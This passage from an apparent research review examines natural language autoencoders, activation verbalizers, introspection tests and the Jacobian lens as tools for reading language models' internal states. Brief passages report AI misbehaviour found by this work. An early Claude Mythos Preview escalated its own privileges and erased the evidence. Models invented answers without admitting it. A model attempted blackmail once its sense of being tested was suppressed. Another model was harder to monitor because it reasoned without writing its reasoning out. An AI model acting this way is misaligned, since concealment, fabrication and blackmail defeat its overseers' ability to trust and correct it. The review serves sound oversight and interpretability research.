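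Another limit is the amount of computation NLAs require. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Because each description has about 500 tokens, describing every activation at one layer in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens. So investigators have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

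### Other models and differences between them

An NLA reads activations from one layer of one model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a way to use one reader for different models. A small adapter converts each model's activations into vectors that the reader can process like words, and the reader answers questions about them. A reader with 4 billion parameters came close to matching a 12-billion-parameter model that read its own activations, and took less than half as long to train. But the adapter was first trained to help reproduce the original text, and later questions were also about that text. The method is therefore better suited to identifying a model's input than its conclusions.

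In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing NLAs, trained only on single activations, could describe sums and differences of activations. They used analogies like the one about "king" and "queen", adding the activations for two words and subtracting the activation for a third. At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the word that completed the analogy, and almost none named the subtracted word. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the right answer even more often, so the verbalizer was not simply moving from one of those words to a related one.

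If differences between activations have meaningful descriptions, researchers can study what fine-tuning changed by giving a model and its fine-tuned version the same text, subtracting one activation from the other, and describing the result. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with models trained to conceal a secret word, and the NLA produced the word for most of them. This worked even at positions before the user's message, where the activations can't depend on what the user asks. However, "book" appeared in the descriptions for nearly every model, so its appearance is weak evidence that the NLA detected it as a secret word.

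NLAs did less well at identifying models trained to give harmful advice. An automated judge graded investigators' conclusions from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an Activation Oracle and 3.55 with a method that needs no training. An investigator that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions typically began with a text's genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. As a result, the investigator often took the genre to be the main finding.

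Existing NLAs usually worked about as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of their models as on the originals, though reconstruction was clearly worse for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested. Qwen's NLA was unusable on a version of Qwen with extensive further training on code.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading text alone. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

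## Whether the translations are true

When Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders, it counted an explanation of an activation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can pass this test just by identifying an activation, or giving enough information to pick it out from others, without correctly describing what the activation does in the model. They compare it to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him, when nobody has checked the witness's account of what the suspect did that night.

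Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents a decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. Deleting the second, or replacing it with the claim that the activation represents an estimate of the reader's social class, would then hardly change the score. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, the verbalizer scores higher when the claim brings the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not it is true. The swap of "Texas" for "California" features was a different kind of test, because a wrong account of the "Texas" features would have predicted the wrong answer.

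Šekrst and Geld find support in the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions. Deleting a false claim harmed the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text's subject than when it was unrelated. We should expect this if claims help by pointing to roughly the right region of activation space.

The distinction is sound, but Šekrst and Geld go too far in concluding that the score is "completely insensitive" to what a description says an activation does. If an activation carries a plan to end a line with "rabbit", mentioning the plan is a good way to identify the activation. Training therefore puts some pressure on the verbalizer to name contents correctly. The pressure is weaker for claims about purposes, since many purposes could go with the same words.

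### A belief, or an artificial prompt

Measured test awareness changed as expected in all three comparisons by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. The descriptions go further and attribute to the model a belief that it is being tested. But a state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could produce the same results, because tests usually differ from real requests in these ways too.

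This alternative explains the intervention less well than it explains the other two comparisons. The added vector came from prompts that differed in whether they mentioned a test, so formatting alone is an unlikely explanation, although the vector might have carried only the topic of testing. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations using clumsy, artificial-looking requests from real users and tests that look entirely natural.

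Šekrst and Geld also argue that the advice to check descriptions by other methods is hardest to follow in the cases that most need checking. Researchers can check a planned rhyme by intervention, but they have no independent record of the truth about test awareness, hidden goals or deception in a released model.

Investigators already use descriptions in such cases. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) recount in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The removal is documented, but reconstruction doesn't verify this kind of claim about motive.

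Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will take such text as testimony. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and some journalists reported that the method reveals a model's actual thoughts. A regulator might then treat a description as a confession, or the absence of suspicious descriptions as proof of innocence. When a person says cilantro tastes like soap, we believe her because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. Nobody has established that verbalizers are reliable about what activations do.

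Even people are often wrong about their reasons. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photos, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers could tell these reasons were wrong because they had recorded the original choice, but there is usually no such record of a model's suspicions.

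### Swapping "king" and "queen"

A simple construction proves that reconstruction can't guarantee truth. Let *V* be the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, and let *s* be the operation that replaces every "king" in a text with "queen" and every "queen" with "king". Doing this twice restores the original text. Now change the verbalizer so that it writes *s*(*V*(*h*)) for an activation *h*, and change the reconstructor so that it applies *s* to every description before reading it. The new round trip gives

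*R*(*s*(*s*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)).

Every reconstruction is unchanged, so a system that explained 70% of the variance still does. But the description of a passage about Elizabeth I has changed from "an English queen addresses an army" to "an English king addresses an army", which is false when read as ordinary English.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that, in general, the operation *s* can be any one-to-one relabelling of texts without changing any score that depends only on the round trip. It also proves that someone who reads the relabelled descriptions does exactly as well as someone who reads the originals but applies the relabelling in their head. A reader's success therefore depends on whether the system's code matches the reader's language, which no reconstruction score can show. The driver in Lewis's game similarly needs to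 know which lamp code the keeper is using.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes. The verbalizer starts out writing English, and the penalty for changing its word choices discourages it from changing them wholesale. Denamganaï also allows that, among the systems training produces, those with better reconstruction might be easier to read correctly, which has to be settled by experiment.

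### Rejecting a near miss

Denamganaï tested the public autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model read each conversation and wrote short, true accounts of four aspects of it, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then made up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example from trademarks to copyright. The new content could not appear in the conversation. A judge model that saw the conversation had to accept the original account and prefer it to each altered version, regardless of which came first.

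Various readers then had to find the true account in each line-up. Some had only the description of one activation from near the end of the conversation, while others had the conversation itself. If *A* is the average share of rivals that a reader ranks below the true account, with ties counted as half, guessing gives 0.5. But the wording of a line-up can give away the answer, so Denamganaï also measured a floor *F*, the same reader's score with evidence from the wrong conversation. The reported gain is

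(*A* − *F*)/(1 − *F*).

With Qwen's descriptions, a language model scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, which is 12% of the possible gain over the floor (0.052/0.437). With Gemma's descriptions, the figure was about 25%. When the same language model read the conversations, it was 92 to 100%.

The task was much easier when the wrong answers were true accounts of other conversations. Readers that used Qwen's descriptions or activations then gained 58 to 74%, apart from one small model that failed. The descriptions therefore identify a conversation fairly well but help little in rejecting a slightly false account of it, as we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's distinction.

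The verbalizer may not be the only cause of these results. A linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17% against close rivals, and 5% when the true account was paraphrased, so one activation from the end of a conversation may contain few of the details. Each reader also saw only one description, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur across several. The scores from the conversations are high partly because the judge that filtered the rivals had read the same text. Other tools did no better. A language model that used an Activation Oracle's answers for Gemma gained 19%, though the oracle got only a generic request to describe the text.

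A second experiment concerned whether a hint caused the model's answer, which a reader can't determine from the conversation alone. Suppose the model picks B on a multiple-choice question, but switches to D when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D. In this case, the hint caused the answer. In the matching control, the professor favours B, which the model also picks without the hint. Both conversations contain a hint followed by the answer it suggests, so a reader can only distinguish them by seeing the model's answer without the hint.

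Linear probes on the activation just before the answer could partly separate these cases. They ranked a case in which the hint caused the answer above a control 72 to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. Some of this accuracy could come from the model's knowledge of the right answers, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong one. But on one set of questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, where such knowledge couldn't help, its probe still ranked the cases correctly 84% of the time.

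Readers that used the descriptions gained at most 8%, and none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. This is stronger evidence against the verbalizers than the line-ups are, because the activations contained the information. Denamganaï examined only one position, so descriptions at other positions might still mention the hint.

### Claims that make no difference

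*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, such as a different name, and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference, with 4.2% under the most lenient of three thresholds and 1.6% under the strictest.

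These figures are lower bounds. In a control, a test of this kind detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The 98% of claims that made no difference aren't necessarily false, since a true claim can make no difference if the rest of the description already identifies the activation. Reconstruction quality held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject, so much of the detail missing from the verbalizer's descriptions was probably never in the activations.

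Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial settings. He built every text by filling slots in a fixed template, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. The word "silver" in a description might, for example, stand for a story set in a market. For the affected slots, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

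He then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions. The share of claims that mattered in the affected slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter. If the new reconstructor were simply weaker, true claims should have mattered less too, so the false wording was a convention between the verbalizer and its original reconstructor.

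Evidence for such codes in released systems is weaker. Denamganaï had Gemma's reconstructor compare Qwen's descriptions with the accounts in the line-ups, and it rejected false accounts about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 percentage points with the original accounts but lost by 18 with paraphrased ones, which Denamganaï could not explain. Gemma's pair may share some conventions, but these can't be the main reason that readers struggled with both systems. In the earlier tests on Claude, paraphrasing and shuffling descriptions did little harm, which is also evidence against such codes.

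### Starting from falsehoods

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed the guesses that Claude supplies for the warm start of an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. They first gave every guess an extra sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from all descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

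The researchers then asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. After a warm start on these guesses, an autoencoder explained 33% of the variance in the activations, compared with 61% for a normal one. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 68% and 70%, nearly closing the gap without making the descriptions true. Claude judged only 0.7% of the claims from the system started on false guesses plausible, meaning true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal system, where the share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

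Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and that word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each guess about the final word explained 67% of the variance. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use.

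Their experiments used one small, older model and relatively little training data. They report that the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did considerably better, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible. Its reconstruction score was 61%, lower than theirs, which is another sign that the score is a poor measure of whether the translations are true.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four released autoencoders, including one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. When the researchers retrained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction quality improved. Yet the descriptions remained useful.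 A judge that saw only a description from one of the released autoencoders could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

A description can get details wrong and still be informative. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" as someone's actual full name. The names are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is giving a person's real name. The percentages may also overstate the problem. If a description correctly reported that a model suspected a user of being Russian, but the text didn't support that claim, the claim would count against the description.

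### More than the text contains

A description can also be accurate without adding anything to what investigators could learn from the text. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues asked whether such tools convey "privileged information" about the model under study. According to Denamganaï's summary of their study, readers could solve existing benchmarks from the input text alone, and verbalizers often reported their own knowledge instead of the other model's. The same doubt arose about the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive, whose verbalizer started as a copy of that model.

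For facts that the text settles, another of Denamganaï's propositions limits what any such tool can add. If *Y* is such a fact, *T* the text, *h* the activation and *Z* the description, then

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *h*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *T*),

where *I* is mutual information. A description can't contain more information about the fact than the activation, or the activation more than the text. But a description might still make the information easier to use.

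Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The activations apparently contained information that the model didn't use when asked about the text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen, so the text contained the information too. The descriptions therefore revealed something about what Qwen had encoded, which matters to an auditor even if a stronger model could have worked out the answers without them.

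### Checks and repairs

The simplest reply is that no one has to rely on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up each of their case studies with another method, and Šekrst and Geld want to make this routine. They propose listing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and marking the latter as hypotheses until they pass a test. The test could edit one claim at a time, using the method that changed "rabbit" to "mouse". If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is no evidence for that claim. Šekrst and Geld also suggest reporting the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate for the rest. That seems sensible as a warning, but claims about the model's thinking may be wrong less often than claims about the text.

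A different approach is to change what training rewards. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could verify and a penalty for false ones. When they applied both throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Applying them only in a short phase at the end worked better, making checkable claims considerably more accurate with little loss on most other measures. But the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them.

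Lek and colleagues point out that the reconstruction reward can fail to credit a true and informative description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the verbalizer says only that it is horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). When activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest expected squared error is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the average of the possible activations. This error is 2 with or without the description, so the description doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward.

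Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a version of the activation blurred by random noise, which it has to remove. If the blurred activation lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is now useful because it rules out (0, 1). On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, an open Swiss model, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful overall as those of standard autoencoders trained in the same study, and fewer of their claims lacked support.

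| Model | Unsupported or contradicted, standard | Unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The improvement is real, but most claims still lack support. The new reward is sensitive to more information about the activation, but a false phrase can still earn it by helping to remove the noise.

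*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first tries to rebuild the source text from an activation, rather than producing a free-form description. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. Training favours versions that preserve the general meaning, details, names and numbers. The system scored up to 17 percentage points higher than the best earlier method on recovering general meaning, and up to 9 points higher on details. Users can compare the rebuilt text with the original, but because the method rebuilds the source text, it is better suited to finding out what a model read than what it concluded.

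Dingeto changes the target model instead of the tool that reads it. His method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during the model's training and rewards the model for keeping chosen content easy for them to read, such as whether a certain word occurred. In the artificial settings, new verbalizers then stated this content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real model, 44% of the words a verbalizer reported were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. Newly trained probes did better than the verbalizer, so Dingeto recommends using them to check its output.

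The method had little or no measurable effect on Pythia's ability to predict text when it covered 64 words, but clearly reduced that ability when it covered 512. The content also became harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stayed in place. Developers have to decide in advance what should remain readable, which is difficult for motives they haven't thought of. A model may also keep content readable without using it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, behaviour barely changed.

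Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations, published in November 2026, test tools on tasks closer to an audit. In one, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it invented an answer without admitting it. Descriptions of these cases sometimes used phrases such as "mock license records", and only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts wrongly indicated an invention. But the results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the description tool.

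In another evaluation, 30 questions had the correct option marked, and the 31st had a wrong option marked. A judge used a description to decide whether the mark had misled the model or the model would have made the same mistake anyway. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, even when the verbalizer also received activations from other layers and earlier positions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools, including these autoencoders, were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting the effects of changes to a prompt.

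Another possibility is that the activations contain this information but the descriptions omit it. Denamganaï's probes found some of it in activations whose descriptions never mentioned the hint. The models and tasks were different, so both explanations could be right. A probe trained on Bazzani and Mossing's examples would help decide between them. If it succeeded where the descriptions failed, the verbalizer would be leaving out information that auditors need. On some of Bazzani and Mossing's other tasks, such as naming the method behind a mathematical answer, scores fell with longer training even as reconstruction kept improving.

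## What a model can report about its own concepts

A verbalizer describes another model's activations, but most users ask a model directly what it is thinking or how it reached an answer. The reply can be very wrong, as it was when Claude said it had carried the 1. Even a correct reply may be little evidence of introspection. If a conversation is about bridges and the model says it is thinking about bridges, anyone who had read the conversation could have said the same.

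A model has privileged access to one of its states if it has information about that state that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily a test can be passed without such access. In an earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a Llama model. Given some examples labelled with their groups, the model labelled new sentences fairly well, as if it had access to its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them. When the labels followed an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

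### Planting a concept

Researchers can avoid this problem with concept injection, which plants a concept that nothing in the text suggests. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) made vectors for 50 words. For each word, he recorded a Claude model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. In the injection trials, he added a word's vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

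With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have only about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably below 3%.

Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread whatever the question is. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, when it could not yet have inferred the concept from its own text. He also added the vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. The model's ability to report injections depends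 heavily on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey replaced the model's reply to a sentence with one unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If he had added the "bread" vector to its activations before that reply, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. The model's answer therefore depends on its earlier activations as well as the text. But the answer was still false, much like the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had not chosen.

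### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models, using 821 concepts and excluding incoherent replies. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapted the test to models that also process images. The table gives the highest rates at any layer for the two large models and the reported rates for a small image model.

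| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | None |

All three models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partly identified the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. They attribute correct guesses to the injected vector's ordinary tendency to make a model mention the concept it represents.

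*Did I See It or Think It?* partly supports this. Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept more often when asked for the first word that came to mind (8.7% of trials) than when asked about injected thoughts. Gemma-3-27B showed the opposite pattern, so at least one model may do more than guess.

Even the claim that models notice injected thoughts is open to dispute. With a strong injection at one layer, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same layer, so a tendency to accept strange suggestions explains only part of the result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) finds moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts, and argues that no single linear confound can explain detection.

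In Lindsey's design, the model's internal state is unusual only in trials with an injection, so a model could succeed by reporting anything unusual. To find out what the models detect, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but its activations are left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported injected thoughts in this condition too. When the researchers offered manipulation by the prompt as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell it from an injection.

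This is good evidence that these models do not recognise injections as injections. It is weaker evidence that they know nothing about their states, since a prompt about an obsession with apples presumably does make the activations represent apples, and the model may be wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. They also require a second-order representation, a state that represents another of the model's states, and they argue that accurate reports alone can't establish this. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long might be very accurate without representing the activation as a state of the model.

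### Training a model to explain itself

Models can learn to do better on such tests. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that, after training, correctly named a briefly injected concept that had not been used in the training. But training studies need good controls. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) checks for a bias towards "yes" by asking a Llama model, during injections, whether it believes that 1 + 1 = 3. The difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" averaged about zero, which means the two answers were about equally likely. This difference also had a correlation of 0.999 with the difference for the question about injected thoughts. The paper treats the average of zero as evidence against a bias, but these results seem more like evidence of a general bias.

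In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and other models to describe which texts activate a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received the feature's direction in place of a word's vector and learned from existing descriptions of other features. All the models had the same evidence, so if Llama 3.1 8B did best, it might have privileged access to its own features.

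| Model trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The first score measures agreement with existing labels, and the second measures how well a description predicts where a direction is active. Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, explained it equally well. The large Llama also improved considerably once Li and colleagues trained a linear map to match its activations to those of the small one. They conclude that similarity between activations predicts how well one model explains another.

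Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already processes vectors in its own format, while another model first has to learn to translate them. The results for the two smaller Llama models support this reply, since nobody would say that Llama 3 8B introspects on Llama 3.1 8B. Strictly speaking, the successful "self-explainer" also explains another model, because it is a fine-tuned copy of the original, which stays fixed.

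The reply is less complete for another of Li and colleagues' tasks, which involves no activation vectors. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how removing a hint such as "Hint: B" would change Qwen's answers to multiple-choice questions. Qwen got the whole prediction right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Translation between vector formats can't explain this gap, but a copy of Qwen could compute what it would answer without the hint and report that. Its report would then contain information that an outside observer lacked, even if the model had no representation of its own states. This ability is useful in practice because, before training, Qwen reported that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although it mattered in about half.

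### Words a model is disposed to say

The studies described so far test whether a model's reports reflect its states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead searches the states for those that a model could report if asked. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

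If *h*(*t*) is the activation at a middle layer and position *t*, a small change to it will slightly change the last layer's activation at that position and every later position *t*′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The lens averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J* = E[∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

It then decodes *J* *h* in the way the logit lens decodes *h*:

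softmax(*U* norm(*J* *h*)),

where *U* is again the unembedding matrix.

Suppose the rows of *U* for "Austin", "Sacramento" and "rabbit" are again (1, 2), (2, −1) and (0, −1), and a middle layer contains the vector (1, −0.5). Without the rescaling, the logit lens gives scores of 0, 2.5 and 0.5, so it ranks "Sacramento" highest. But if later layers on average turn (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), then *J* *h* is (0.5, 1), and the Jacobian lens gives scores of 2.5, 0 and −1, correctly ranking "Austin" highest.

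Averaging over many contexts is meant to separate a model's general readiness to say a word from how it uses a state in one particular text. The average can mislead, however, because an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out. If a direction makes "bank" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains why the average can still come close to the best linear readout, and how non-linear processing makes it less accurate.

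The lens gives each token its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. The part of an activation in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

### Reporting, holding in mind and reasoning

A lens reading is a tool's description, so Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model itself could do with the concepts the lens finds. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". Some success was to be expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words.

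In a more informative comparison, the researchers split each ordinary concept vector, of the kind Lindsey had used, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the outside part.

In one version of the injected-thought test, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and the model usually named the concept they had injected. Because the researchers supplied that claim, this version tests whether the model can name an injected concept, not whether it can notice one. Without an injection, the most likely answer was "elephant", a word the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. Some guesses that seem random may therefore be reports of a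 concept that the question itself evoked.

The model could also represent concepts on request. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly while the lens showed "orange". When told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept was not mentioned.

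To test silent reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer, and that the swaps did not work merely because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

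The same approach gives causal evidence about test awareness. In a scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After removal of the directions for these and related words, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model apparently used these internal states to decide what to do, whether they represented a test or just an artificial prompt.

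### What stays out of reach

Most of a model's processing does not depend on its reportable concepts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it was using different information to choose the language of its writing than to report the language of the passage.

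In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Changing these numbers altered its answer but did not affect where it broke lines. The model can thus put some information into a reportable form when a question requires it, while another part of the network uses that information without doing so.

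The lens has a direction only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, though *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that later work extends the lens to longer expressions. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing reportable or the lens fails to read what is there. Even in the middle layers, some of the word lists it produces make no sense to them.

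Researchers compare the J-space to a global workspace, a theory of the brain in which a small amount of selected information becomes available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that in people these processes include the ones that produce speech, so being able to report something is a key sign that it has entered the workspace.

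They find the parallel striking but have reservations. The theory predicts brain cells specialised for the workspace, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Information also circulates in loops in the brain, but not in a transformer while it computes a single token. The figure of 25 active words also seemed too high to them, since people can hold only three or four items in mind. Further tests by Gurnee and colleagues narrowed this last difference. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at any point, and one or two at any single layer.

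Dehaene and Naccache also point out that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thought, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect a similar limit in Claude and cite its mistaken account of how it adds. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49, so the intermediate results are in a form the model could report. But the numbers alone don't show how the model got from one to the next.
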